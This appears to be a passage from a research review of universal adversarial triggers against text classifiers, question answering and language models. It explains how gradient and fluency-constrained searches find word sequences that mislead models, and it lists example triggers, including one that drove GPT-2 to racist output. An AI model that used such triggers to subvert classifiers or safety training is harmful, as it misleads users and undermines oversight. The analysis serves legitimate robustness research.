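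Longer triggers were also generally easier to notice when Xu and colleagues showed 19 people sets of four contract sentences and asked which one had been altered. Participants were 21% more accurate and 19% faster when the search could use word fragments and special tokens than when it was limited to whole words, and they found each trigger with an obvious fragment more than 90% of the time. The participants came from the researchers' own circle and, unlike a consumer skimming the terms of service, knew to look for an insertion.

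## Why the same words mislead a model on many inputs (2019 to 2023)

The 2019 search finds triggers but does not show why "nobody" makes a model label almost every entailed hypothesis a contradiction, or why one word can outweigh the rest of so many different texts. Researchers have looked for the cause in the training data, the shortcuts that question-answering models learn, pretrained word embeddings, and the geometry of the embedding space. These explanations are compatible, and most of the evidence for them comes from small models.

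### Words that give the label away

The crowdworkers who wrote SNLI's hypotheses left clues to the labels. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, call these clues annotation artifacts and trace them to habits that probably saved the workers time. For an entailed hypothesis, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For a neutral one, they added a purpose or a modifier such as "sad" or "favorite". For a contradiction, they used a negation or described someone as sleeping, which contradicts nearly any activity. "Cat" is also a clue to contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. A simple classifier that received only the hypothesis labelled 67% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label.

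To find the words that give a label away, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(word, label) = ln [ *p*(word, label) / ( *p*(word) × *p*(label) ) ]

The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would if they were unrelated. Suppose the three labels are equally common and a word occurs 300 times, 270 of them in contradictions. If the word and the label were unrelated, about 100 of those occurrences would be in contradictions, so the word's PMI with contradiction is ln(270/100) = 0.99. A word that occurs equally often with all three labels has a PMI of 0 with each.

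Rare words distort this measure. A word that occurs only three times, always in contradictions, has a PMI of ln(3/1) = 1.10, higher than that of the common word, even though three occurrences could be due to chance. Gururangan and colleagues therefore add 100 to every count. The common word then has an adjusted count of 370 in contradictions out of 600 in total, which gives a PMI of 0.62, while the rare word has 103 out of 303 and a PMI of 0.02.

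Wallace and colleagues ranked all the words in SNLI's hypotheses by their pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each target label, then looked up the percentile ranks of ten trigger words for that label. A word at the 95th percentile has a higher PMI with the label than 95% of all words.

| Label that the trigger aims for | Trigger words above the 95th percentile | Percentiles of the others |
|---|---|---|
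| Contradiction | 10 of 10 | none |
| Neutral | 8 of 10 | 27, 75 |
| Entailment | 5 of 10 | 22, 31, 60, 69, 85 |

"Nobody" ranks highest of all for contradiction. The match is loosest for entailment, the label that triggers rarely manage to produce.

A high rank shows only that triggers and artifacts coincide. Wallace and colleagues therefore ran the test in reverse, choosing words by PMI alone and placing them in front of entailed hypotheses. The accuracy of Decomposable Attention fell from 89.5% to 2.3% with "no", 1.5% with "tv" and 3.8% with "naked". The result for "no" is hard to interpret because the word can change the correct label. "Tv" is not a negation, yet it lowered accuracy the most of the three. The gradient search found a slightly stronger word, "nobody", which lowered accuracy to 0.15%, but counting words in the training data would have worked nearly as well.

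Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *MINIMAL*, also found triggers using only the model, without any real texts. They started with the word "the" repeated, replaced words until the model was as confident as possible in one label, and ran the usual trigger search on the resulting strings, which they call class impressions. For SNLI, triggers found with 400 such strings worked about as well as those found with 9,000 real pairs, even when the researchers generated only hypotheses, without premises. One trigger found this way, "zebras", lowered ESIM's accuracy on entailed pairs from 91% to 0.5%. Because the search used no premises, the trigger's effect can hardly depend on them.

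Singla and colleagues also argue that class impressions consist of artifacts, but their numbers support this only loosely. Across three datasets, the words average between the 68th and 82nd PMI percentile, compared with about the 50th for randomly chosen words. They then placed single words from one label's impressions in front of examples with another label, and "nap" lowered accuracy from 91% to 2%. "Nap" was more likely a contradiction word added to entailed pairs, because 91% is ESIM's accuracy on those pairs and "nap" resembles "sleeping", which crowdworkers used in contradictions. The paper, however, describes it as an entailment word added to contradictions.

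PMI shows that a word predicts a label, but not why the word should override everything else in the pair. "Nobody" occurs in only about 0.1% of SNLI's contradictions, so the models could have ignored it in training and done almost as well. The models also use both the premise and cues in the hypothesis. On the test pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, Gururangan and colleagues measured accuracies of 69% for Decomposable Attention and 71% for ESIM, against 92% to 93% on the rest. It remains unclear why a rare cue outweighs the other evidence almost every time.

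Artifacts also explain less on other tasks. Xu and colleagues added the eight words with the highest PMI for fair contract clauses to unfair ones, and LEGAL-BERT's accuracy fell only from 80% to about 76%. Eight words chosen by a version of PMI that favours frequent words lowered it to about 60%. A gradient trigger of the same length, placed in the middle of the clause, lowered it to 16.9%, so word statistics reproduced about a third of the drop caused by the trigger.

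Li, Liu and colleagues report mixed results for sentiment and news. One of their triggers, "quickinfo", occurs 1,813 times in the training articles, always under the target label "business", yet it ranks only 13,250th by PMI. Without smoothing, every word that occurs only in business articles has the same, maximal PMI, so "quickinfo" must be tied with thousands of rare words. The raw counts are better evidence here, and they support the artifact explanation. For two triggers found on self-attention networks for film reviews, however, the counts are evidence against that explanation. "Mess" occurred with the target label in one of its 30 uses, and "pleasurable" in none of its four.

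They also tried the five film-review words with the highest PMI as triggers. These succeeded on 10% to 20% of inputs for an LSTM, 10% to 50% for a convolutional network and 0% for a self-attention network. Li, Liu and colleagues conclude that self-attention resists artifacts. The test is weak because, without smoothing, the highest-ranked words may be ones that appeared only once or twice in the training data. Triggers found by the gradient search still succeeded against the self-attention network 43% of the time.

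Hypotheses written by language models contain label clues, as those written by crowdworkers do. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers can predict labels from the hypothesis alone when a large language model wrote the data. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses did better on those of other language models than on SNLI, so the models may share writing patterns. Among the contradiction cues that *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists for a hypothesis-only model on SNLI, "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" are still the strongest.

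### Why contradictions resist the attack

One-word triggers cut accuracy on entailed pairs to nearly zero but lowered it on contradictions by only 8 to 19 points. Wallace and colleagues suspect that words shared by the premise and hypothesis are responsible for the difference. Crowdworkers seem to have written many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the caption. Gururangan and colleagues found that the premise contains every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of entailed pairs but only 0.2% of the others. A model can learn from this that shared words mean entailment. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) illustrates the error with "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The second sentence doesn't follow from the first, but ordinarily trained models nearly always label such pairs as entailment.

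An attacker would have to add words from the premise to exploit this bias on a contradiction pair. A universal trigger is the same for every pair, so it can't be tailored to each premise.

Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) report measurements in *Looking at the Overlooked* that fit this account, although they did not study triggers. They trained BERT on MultiNLI, tested it on SNLI, and sorted the pairs by overlap, the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. Neutral and contradictory pairs both count as "not entailed".

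| Overlap | Accuracy on entailed pairs | Accuracy on pairs not entailed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.7% | 13.3% |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% |
| Above 0%, under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% |

The strong bias towards entailment appears only when every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. If an eight-word hypothesis meets this condition, adding one word that is not in the premise to the front lowers the overlap to 8/9, or 89%, where the bias almost disappears. A prefix therefore tends to push a pair away from entailment, whatever the word. Rajaee and colleagues found no such bias in BERT before they trained it on inference data, which suggests that the bias comes from the training examples, not from pretraining.

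Overlap explains the direction of the effect but not its size. BERT still labels 93% of entailed pairs correctly in the band just below full overlap, so a small loss of overlap can't explain why "nobody" lowers accuracy to nearly zero.

Triggers meant to produce a neutral label also work poorly on contradictions, which the overlap account doesn't address. "Championship" made Decomposable Attention label 98% of entailed pairs neutral, but "joyously" raised the share of neutral answers on contradictions only from 10% to 29%. This may partly reflect correct reasoning, because a false statement stays false when a detail is added, while a true one can become uncertain. For example, if "the man is asleep" is false, so is "the sad man is asleep".

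### Question types and planted answers

SQuAD has no fixed labels, so researchers had to look for other regularities. One candidate is type matching. A model may pick any span that suits the question word, such as a date for "when", and ignore the rest of the question. To test this, Wallace and colleagues shortened every question to its question word, so that "When was the battle?" became "When?", and put their triggers in front of the paragraphs. BiDAF returned the planted answer to every "who", "when" and "where" question and to 96% of the "why" questions.

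With full questions, the triggers succeeded in 32% to 48% of cases, so the remaining words of a question protect the model more than half the time. The test supports type matching as a reason the model picks a planted name or date. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the words around the planted answer, because Wallace and colleagues report no result for shortened questions with the answer alone.

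"Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP" (2019) examines the trigger words using an adapted form of pointwise mutual information (PMI). It measures how strongly each of the four tokens before and after a correct answer in SQuAD is associated with a question type. "Because" is the token most strongly associated with the position before a "why" answer, and it appears in the "why" trigger. But the same trigger contains "how", which never occurs in that position, and "known", which ranks at the 1st percentile.

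Next they built prefixes from the ten most typical tokens for each position, drawing 20 random combinations per question type and keeping the best. They also shuffled the words of the real triggers ten times. The table shows how often BiDAF returned the planted answer, and its real triggers are those found with two copies of BiDAF.

| Question | Planted answer alone | Typical words, best of 20 | Trigger shuffled, average | Trigger shuffled, best | Trigger as found |
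|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.5% | 31.6% |
| Who | 13.8% | 25.5% | 27.8% | 30.7% | 34.4% |
| When | 28.6% | 29.1% | 21.2% | 38.0% | 39.4% |
| Where | 16.9% | 19.9% | 34.8% | 40.8% | 42.9% |

Typical words clearly helped only on "who" questions, so unlike on SNLI, word association doesn't reproduce the attack. The comparison is somewhat unfair to word association, because Wallace and colleagues tried only 20 random draws and kept the one with the best average over five models instead of the one that worked best against BiDAF.

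The importance of word order varies by question type. In random order, the "where" trigger kept most of its effect, while the "why" trigger lost nearly all of it. A shuffled "when" trigger did worse on average than the date alone, so the wrong order can draw the model away from the planted answer. The effect of placement also varies. When the triggers were moved from the front of the paragraph to the end, the "when" trigger fell from 39.4% to 13.9% and the "where" trigger from 42.9% to 31.6%, but the "why" trigger improved.

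Removing any single token made a trigger weaker on BiDAF, but deletions could make it stronger on the version with ELMo. Shortening the "where" trigger to "where new york where where where", in which "new york" is the planted answer, raised its success on the ELMo version from 30.7% to 51.3%. Apparently the repeated question word works on both models, while the deleted words helped only on the model used in the search. Type matching and sensitivity to neighbouring words therefore explain part of the effect, but nobody has derived a complete SQuAD trigger from them.

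### Shared word embeddings

Many classifiers use pretrained embeddings such as GloVe or FastText instead of learning their own. Two classifiers that use the same embeddings represent a trigger word with the same vector, which could make triggers transfer between them. Li, Liu and colleagues kept the pretrained vectors fixed during training so that no information from the task's data could enter them. They compared attack success on these classifiers with attack success on classifiers whose embeddings were learned for the task.

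Pretrained embeddings sometimes made classifiers much easier to attack. On Yelp reviews, three-word triggers succeeded against a self-attention network 15% of the time when it had learned its own embeddings, 97% with GloVe and 98% with FastText. The same network also became easier to attack on film reviews. The LSTM showed no consistent pattern. GloVe lowered the success rate on film reviews but raised it from 55% to 81% on Yelp. On news articles, the standard search still succeeded against the self-attention network at most 10% of the time, though the single-text shortcut of Li, Liu and colleagues reached 38% with FastText. The study doesn't establish why the effect of pretrained embeddings varies by network and task.

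The transfer results fit the idea better. The table shows how well a trigger found on one Yelp classifier works on another, as a share of the success of a trigger made for that second classifier.

| Trigger found on | Tested on | Same embeddings | The other static embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with FastText | Convolutional network | 80% | 0% |
| | Self-attention network | 42% | 5% |
| LSTM with GloVe | Convolutional network | 31% | 7% |
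| | Self-attention network | 73% | 0% |

On film reviews, triggers transferred easily between GloVe and FastText, so models don't always need to share the exact vectors for a trigger to work on both. Perhaps the two sets of embeddings place sentiment words in similar relations to each other, but the experiment didn't test that. With BERT embeddings, borrowed film-review triggers reached 116% and 156% of the success of custom ones. The custom triggers were weak, so even the 156% ratio corresponds to an actual success rate of only about a quarter.

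Li, Liu and colleagues cite a study from the same year that reached the opposite conclusion, that the network's architecture affects transfer more than its embeddings do. But that study used edits fitted to single texts, and such edits may depend on the network in ways that a universal trigger does not.

### Where triggers lie in embedding space

An embedding represents a token as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so the words in a trigger have locations in that space. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes an early result by Gao and Oates, who in 2019 found one small vector that misleads text classifiers when added to the embedding of every token. An attacker who can only type words can't add this vector directly, but the result suggests that shifting embeddings in a single direction can mislead a classifier on many texts.

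In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) offer a geometric explanation for triggers that make a language model produce a certain kind of text. They conjecture that such a trigger, though it reads as nonsense, acts like a vector in the region of embedding space that holds the text it was optimized to produce. If so, GPT-2 would process the 2019 trigger much as it processes a racist sentence, and continue with more racist text.

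Subhash and colleagues first confirmed that the attack works on newer models. On DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, a five-token trigger lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%, and a ten-token trigger lowered it to 0.4%. On negative reviews, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 10% with five tokens and 1.6% with ten. OPT-350M, a language model with 350 million parameters, produced racist text when given the trigger made for GPT-2, though they report no rate. These results are not evidence about geometry, since the embedding analysis covers only the smallest GPT-2.

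For that analysis, they assembled ten groups of sentences. The first contained the 2019 trigger and three variants, the second contained the racist statements used to find the trigger, and the third contained other racist text. ChatGPT wrote the other seven, which included random sentences, praise of several racial and religious groups, and sentences about climate change. For each sentence, they averaged the vectors from GPT-2's final layer into one list of 768 numbers. They then shortened these lists with UMAP, which maps points to fewer dimensions and is designed to keep neighbours close. The triggers lay nearest to the two racist groups. This held for a range of UMAP settings, for up to 250 dimensions and for four distance measures.

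Subhash and colleagues warn that dimensionality reduction may give an incomplete picture. They tried three methods and present the one they found most informative. Another possible explanation is that the trigger lies near racist text because it names a racial group. Sentences praising the group lay farther away, which counts against this explanation. But ChatGPT wrote those sentences, so the distance may partly reflect a difference in style.

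Two more triggers, one optimized for flat-earth claims and one for anti-vaccination claims, also lay close to their target texts. But they were also close to sentences that took the opposite side, so their location reflected the topic and not the opinion. GPT-2 sometimes continued them with a defence of vaccination or a round earth.

Only six of the 24 possible orders of the 2019 trigger's four words led to coherent racist text, and five of those six orders ended with the name of the racial group. The average of the words' input embeddings is the same in every order, so any geometric explanation has to involve what the network computes from the sequence. Subhash and colleagues do not report whether the failed orders lie farther from the racist text than the successful ones, which would test such an explanation directly. When they replaced the name of the racial group with each of 100 random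 English words, five replacements gave harmful output. They also found no conclusive sign of unusual attention to trigger tokens in DistilBERT, though attention is examined again in later work on chat models.

### From small classifiers to larger models

The evidence is strongest for SNLI classifiers because it comes from an intervention. Researchers used word counts to predict which words would mislead the models, and accuracy collapsed when they added those words. The shortened questions provide similar evidence that BiDAF relies on question words. For LEGAL-BERT, a larger network than either, the same kind of prediction accounted for only part of the effect.

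GPT-2 has no fixed labels to associate words with, so the PMI test doesn't carry over to it directly. The evidence for GPT-2 shows only that some triggers lie near some texts, and no experiment has moved a trigger through the space to see whether its effect changes accordingly. Subhash and colleagues use the geometric idea to suggest that longer triggers work better because more tokens leave more room for meaning. They also observe that triggers transfer among several models that split text in the same way. These conjectures come from models with at most 350 million parameters, while chat models are far larger and have been further trained to refuse harmful requests.

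## Prefixes that read like ordinary English (2020 to 2026)

The triggers of 2019 mislead models but are easy to spot. "Zoning tapping fiennes" is three rare words in no grammatical order. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, found that these words occur an average of 14 times in the classifier's training data, compared with 6,700 for the words of ordinary SST reviews. Word frequency is a crude test because including a single "the" in a three-word trigger would raise the average far above 14, yet a human reader would still see nonsense. Since 2020, several groups have therefore looked for triggers that work on many inputs and also read like English.

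### Searching among sentences

The search of Wallace and colleagues replaces one token at a time, and nothing in its loss rewards words that fit together. Song and colleagues' method, Natural Universal Trigger Search (NUTS), searches instead among the noise vectors of an ARAE, the kind of autoencoder that Zhao, Dua and Singh used to attack single sentences. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random noise vector *n*₀. The ARAE turns it into a latent vector and then into a short run of words, which serves as the trigger.
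2. Put the trigger in front of texts that share a correct label, and compute the target model's loss for that label.
3. Pass the gradient of this loss back through the target model and the ARAE to the noise vector, using a method similar to Gumbel-softmax to get past the choice of words.
4. Move the noise vector a step along the gradient, so that the loss for the correct label rises.
5. If the vector now lies further than a distance ε from *n*₀, pull it back to that distance.
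6. Decode the new vector and repeat, for 1,000 steps in all.

Steps 4 and 5 together are

*n* ← Π[*n* + η∇*L*]

where η is the step size and Π is the projection that pulls the vector back into a ball of radius ε around *n*₀. If *n*₀ is (0, 0), ε is 10 and a step leads to (12, 9), which is 15 away, the projection returns (8, 6). Without it, the search could wander off to vectors unlike any that the ARAE met in training, and the ARAE would decode them into bad English. Song and colleagues tried radii from 2 to 50. Small ones left too few sentences to choose from, and large ones produced unnatural text.

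A radius of 10 is still large. If the noise vector has 100 numbers, as in the attack of Zhao, Dua and Singh, two random vectors are only about 14 apart. The search can use a radius this large because a trigger has no original sentence whose meaning it must keep.

Song and colleagues run the search from 256 starting points and rank the resulting triggers by

score = accuracy under attack + 0.05 × GPT-2 loss per token

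The procedure selects the trigger with the lowest score, in which one unit of GPT-2 loss counts as much as five percentage points of accuracy. For example, a trigger that leaves 20% accuracy with a GPT-2 loss of 8 scores 0.60. One that leaves 26% accuracy with a loss of 6.5 scores 0.585, so the procedure selects it even though it is the weaker attack. The procedure took about 2 minutes for a sentiment classifier and 27 for an SNLI classifier.

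### Weaker triggers in better English

Song and colleagues attacked an LSTM on film reviews and ESIM on SNLI, and ran the 2019 search on the same models with the same restricted vocabulary. They found the triggers on the development sets and measured these accuracies on the test sets:

| Texts attacked | No trigger | NUTS: 3 / 5 / 8 words | 2019 search: 3 / 5 / 8 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 89.0% | 43.0% / 25.9% / 27.0% | 18.9% / 10.7% / 15.5% |
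| Negative reviews | 82.6% | 20.0% / 17.1% / 8.6% | 9.1% / 5.3% / 2.9% |
| SNLI, entailment | 89.8% | 0.1% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% / 0.0% |
| SNLI, neutral | 86.5% | 2.5% / 2.3% / 3.3% | 0.1% / 0.0% / 0.0% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 79.8% | 54.6% / 40.1% / 26.8% | 47.2% / 13.4% / 23.0% |

The three-word trigger for negative reviews was "combined energy efficiency", a phrase that could appear in a brochure. The longer triggers are less convincing as English. "The accident forced the empty windows shut down" is nearly a sentence, while "will deliver a deeply affected children from parents" resembles one only superficially.

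On film reviews, the fluent prefixes from NUTS lowered accuracy by 6 to 24 percentage points less than those from the older search, depending on the length and the label. NUTS needed eight words on negative reviews to match the older search's three, and on positive reviews even eight words were not enough. Fluency may not explain the whole gap. Both searches excluded a list of sentiment words, but the older one still found "vividly riveting soar" for negative reviews. Since "riveting" is praise, some of the older search's successes may have come from changing the correct label.

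The SNLI results look stronger than they are, because a fluent prefix adds its own claim to the hypothesis. One five-word trigger for entailed pairs was "a man stabbed his son". A caption about two dogs in a field does not entail a hypothesis that begins this way, so a model that stops predicting "entailment" may well be right. A nonsense word carries this risk too, but a more fluent trigger is harder to dismiss as noise. Song and colleagues did not have anyone relabel the attacked pairs.

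As a control, they picked the best of 256 random ARAE texts without using gradients. On entailed pairs, this reduced accuracy to 0.1% or less at every length, so the gradient search was unnecessary there. The search mattered much more on negative reviews, where the best random three-word text left accuracy at 66.8% and NUTS reduced it to 20.0%.

Triggers also transferred in part between models. Those found on the LSTM lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy by 14 points on positive reviews and 51 on negative ones, compared with drops of 46 to 74 points on the LSTM itself. Triggers found on BERT lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 41 and 25 points. Triggers transferred between an LSTM trained on SST and one trained on IMDB lowered accuracy by 18 to 34 points. Song and colleagues give no transfer figures for the 2019 search on these models, so their experiment doesn't show whether fluent triggers transfer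 better or worse than nonsense ones.

### Grammar checkers and human raters

Two online grammar checkers found fewer errors in the NUTS triggers.

| Errors per word | NUTS | 2019 search |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Scribens | 12.5% | 15.6% |
| Film reviews, Chegg Writing | 21.9% | 28.1% |
| SNLI, Scribens | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| SNLI, Chegg Writing | 8.3% | 20.8% |

These percentages come from very little text. Triggers of three, five and eight words for each of two sentiment labels total 32 words, and the Scribens figures for film reviews correspond to 4 and 5 errors. The SNLI triggers total 48 words, and the Scribens figures for them correspond to 1 and 2 errors. The only sizeable difference is in the Chegg figures for SNLI, which correspond to 4 errors against 10.

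The human study is better evidence. Song and colleagues collected five judgements per item from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. When the triggers were shown alone, raters chose the NUTS trigger as more natural 77.8% of the time and the older trigger 10.9% of the time, and were otherwise unsure. When each trigger preceded a real text, the figures were 61.2% and 21.7%. The advantage probably shrinks because a universal prefix cannot connect to the text that follows it.

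Other raters saw one text at a time and said whether it seemed natural.

| Text | Natural | Unnatural | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a NUTS trigger | 44.3% | 50.5% | 5.2% |
| With a trigger from the 2019 search | 22.8% | 72.0% | 5.2% |
| Without a trigger | 83.1% | 14.4% | 2.5% |

NUTS thus closes a little over a third of the gap between the older triggers and real text, though half of the judgements of it were still unfavourable. The study used 225 texts of each kind, but the NUTS texts drew on only about fifteen different triggers (three lengths for each of five labels). The tiny *p*-values that Song and colleagues report are therefore weak evidence of how other triggers would fare. Workers earned one cent per assignment, which gave them little incentive to read closely.

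### Where the cost comes from

The final ranking by GPT-2 loss barely weakens the attack. Eight-word triggers left 26.8% accuracy on positive reviews and 7.7% on negative ones without the ranking, compared with 27.0% and 8.6% with it. The ranking reduced GPT-2 loss from 8.80 to 6.85 for the triggers used on positive reviews and from 8.88 to 6.65 for those used on negative ones. The corresponding perplexities fell from roughly 6,600 to 940 and from 7,200 to 770.

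Most of the loss in attack strength seems to come from allowing only texts that the ARAE can generate. The random controls measure this effect without using gradients. On negative reviews, the best of 256 random word sequences left accuracy at 20% to 33%, while the best of 256 random ARAE texts left it at 40% to 67%. On positive reviews, the gap was only 2 to 5 points.

Song and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.08 between accuracy under attack and GPT-2 loss among their 256 candidates for negative reviews, and they conclude that there is no inherent trade-off between naturalness and success. Their conclusion holds within these candidates, some of which were both strong and fluent. But all the candidates came from the ARAE, so they cover a narrow range of fluency, and the comparison with free word sequences does show that naturalness reduces success.

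### Claims written around a trigger word

Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, addressed changes to the correct label as well as grammar. They attacked a fact checker built on RoBERTa, a successor of BERT. It reads a claim and a piece of evidence, then classifies the evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it or being insufficient. They found that 8 of the 18 strongest triggers from the ordinary search were negations such as "nothing", which can change the correct label, as on SNLI.

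They therefore added a second objective to the search, which now minimizes both the fact checker's loss for the wrong label and the loss of a model that rates how similar two sentences are in meaning. The second loss is low when the claim keeps its meaning after the trigger is added. The two losses have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, because with equal weights the search tended to keep its starting token. All triggers are single words.

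The table gives the fact checker's F1 score, which falls when the model misses claims that have a given label or assigns that label wrongly. The scores with triggers are averages over the ten best triggers.

| Claims | No trigger | Ordinary search | With the similarity objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.866 | 0.602 | 0.763 |
| Supported, aiming for "refuted" | 0.938 | 0.060 | 0.702 |

Requiring triggers to preserve the claim's meaning removed about 60% of the attack's overall effect, and nearly three quarters of it in the direction where negations had worked best. This loss came from preserving labels, not from making the text fluent. It suggests that much of the original success was not model error, because the triggers had changed the correct label. The requirement also failed to exclude every trigger that changes meaning. "Never" was still the best trigger for supported claims, with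 an F1 of 0.048.

A claim with a trigger word stuck in front still reads badly, so the second stage uses GPT-2 to write new claims containing the triggers. Atanasova and colleagues trained it on fact-checking data in which each example listed one word from the real claim and four random words, followed by the evidence and the claim. This taught GPT-2 to pick a usable word from a list and write a claim with it. For the attack, the list contains five triggers. Given evidence about the first Nobel Prize in Chemistry and a list that included "already", the model wrote "Henricus Van't Hoff was already awarded the Nobel Prize." A filter keeps only claims that contain a trigger and receive the intended label from a separate inference model. The trigger words are universal, but GPT-2 writes a new claim for each piece of evidence.

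Two annotators rated 312 such claims for quality and chose the correct label, with a third to settle disputes.

| Trigger words from | Fact checker's F1 | Quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 0.534 | 4.33 |
| Search with the similarity objective | 0.635 | 4.63 |

The published summary gives the second fall as 23.8%, but a fall from 0.866 to 0.635 is 26.7%, or 23.1 points. The number of claims with each label differs from the 52 that Atanasova and colleagues had planned, so the scores evidently use the annotators' labels. This makes them more trustworthy than scores that assume the claims have their intended labels, which matched the annotators' labels with an F1 of only about 0.6.

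The annotators agreed only moderately on quality and poorly on the label (0.54 and 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The study also had no control in which GPT-2 writes claims around harmless words. "Uganda is against the African Great Lakes region" misled the fact checker, but perhaps any odd sentence would have done so, even without a trigger word.

### Fluency as a term in the loss

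The simplest approach keeps the 2019 search and adds a reward for fluency to its loss. *LinkPrompt* (Xu and Wang, 2024) does this for classifiers that fill in a blank. For example, a classifier takes a review followed by "It was [blank]" and fills in "good" or "bad". The attacker has the pretrained model (RoBERTa) but neither the classifier trained from it nor the task's data, so the search uses general text from Wikipedia to find tokens that stop the model from filling blanks correctly. The total loss is the attack loss plus α times a fluency term, which is the negative of the average probability of each trigger token given the tokens before it.

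Averaging probabilities is a lenient test. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.0001, their average is 0.45, which beats two tokens at 0.3 each. Perplexity, where lower is better, would favor the second pair, at about 3.3 against 105. One very predictable token can therefore offset one that makes no sense, as in the triggers "Loading Results View" and "Related Articles Sega Console Controller", which resemble website menus more than sentences.

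With a well-chosen α, five-token triggers flipped over 70% of correct answers on each of six tasks, and on every task some value of α did better than no fluency term. However, Xu and Wang compared the best of several settings with a single baseline, which favours the fluent triggers by chance alone and may hide a loss of effectiveness from adding fluency. On a BERT classifier, the best fluent triggers of five or seven tokens also beat the baseline on all six tasks, but those of three tokens did worse than the baseline on five.

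ChatGPT chose the fluent triggers over the baseline's in 52% to 93% of comparisons, depending on task and length. But Xu and Wang acknowledge that their triggers lacked naturalness in human evaluations, so ChatGPT's choices show only that the baseline's triggers were worse.

Arockiaraj and colleagues went further in 2026 by requiring grammatical patterns. Their search for three-word triggers on film reviews keeps only candidates that fit a common sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, adjective, noun, and subtracts a penalty from each candidate's score for perplexity under GPT-2. A difference of 1,000 in perplexity changes the score by only 0.05, while the classifier's loss ranges from 0 to 5, so the penalty removes only the worst gibberish and the grammar comes mostly from the required patterns.

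Accuracy on positive reviews fell to about 4%, compared with 8.6% under the unrestricted search in the same study, and accuracy on negative reviews fell to 12.1%, compared with 9.3%. These results seem to remove the trade-off, but this search, like the others in the study, was free to use sentiment words, and its trigger for positive reviews was "irredeemably disgusting garbage". The study is self-described project work, has no human ratings, and reports accuracy only on the development set. It shows that a search can find grammatical insults, which is a much easier problem than the one Song and colleagues tried to solve.

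### Common words and natural sentences against a decision model

*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, autumn 2026) describes a search for universal suffixes against a newer kind of target, a single model that serves as a classifier for many tasks. The model, TypeSafe's commercial Jev, returns a probability for each possible answer to a question that a developer has written. The search program uses only these probabilities. It edits word sequences at random and keeps those that most raise the average probability of the wrong answer on ten documents. It draws mainly on a list of about 110 entries, most of them common words and punctuation. It excludes any word that names the subject of the question, such as "team" or "league" when the question is whether a news text is about sports.

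One suffix per dataset flipped 114 of 264 new documents (43%) across nine datasets, while a neutral note flipped none. Liu and colleagues left film reviews out of the total because added text can change a review's sentiment, a problem most earlier studies did not address. Liu's team did not test fluency, and some suffixes contain stray characters. But a suffix made of common words would get past the crudest check, the frequency count that exposes the 2019 triggers, even if it were not good English.

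So far, additions seem to read naturally only when they are written for a particular text. *JevOut* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write background sentences for each question separately, with up to 64 queries to the target, and redirected 61.4% of Jev's correct answers to a wrong option chosen in advance. On three other decision systems, the rates were 64.9% to 73.2%. Three raters then judged 250 of the successful additions. For 91.6% of them, a majority found that the text was natural, left the correct answer unchanged and gave no decisive evidence for another answer. The tasks differ from those in *FlipJev*, so the gap between 61.4% and the 43% reported there does not show how much universality lowers the success rate. The ratings are more informative, because a sentence written for one question can take up its subject, which a prefix meant for every text cannot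 do.

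## Universal token sequences and large language models (2020 to 2026)

Shortly after the 2019 attacks, *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, including Wallace, 2020) used a variant of the search for universal triggers to find prompts that improve a model's answers. In 2023, a related method produced suffixes that made chat models answer requests they were trained to refuse. Researchers have since disagreed about how often these suffixes work on models other than the ones they were built on.

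### A trigger that helps

A researcher can test what BERT or RoBERTa has learned about sentiment, without training it further, by adding "this movie was [blank]" to a review and comparing the probabilities of "fantastic" and "terrible". The classifiers that *LinkPrompt* attacks use this kind of prompt. If the model does badly, the wording of the prompt may be at fault, so Shin and colleagues use a program to choose the wording. The program adds the same few tokens to every review and replaces them one at a time, using the gradient as the 2019 search does, but it raises the probability of the correct label instead of a wrong one. A label's probability is the sum of the probabilities of a small set of words, which are also chosen by a program.

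The table gives accuracy on the two-label film reviews.

| Model | Hand-written prompt | AutoPrompt | Model trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.2% | 82.3% | 93.5% |
| RoBERTa | 85.2% | 91.4% | 96.7% |

The best prompt for RoBERTa put "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" between the review and the blank. This is as nonsensical as "zoning tapping fiennes", but it made the model more accurate than the hand-written prompt did. The comparison favours AutoPrompt somewhat, because its search used labelled reviews and could choose several words for each label, while the hand-written prompt had only one. On questions about facts, AutoPrompt's first answer was right 43.3% of the time, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier method that used a single prompt.

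### From helpful prompts to refusals

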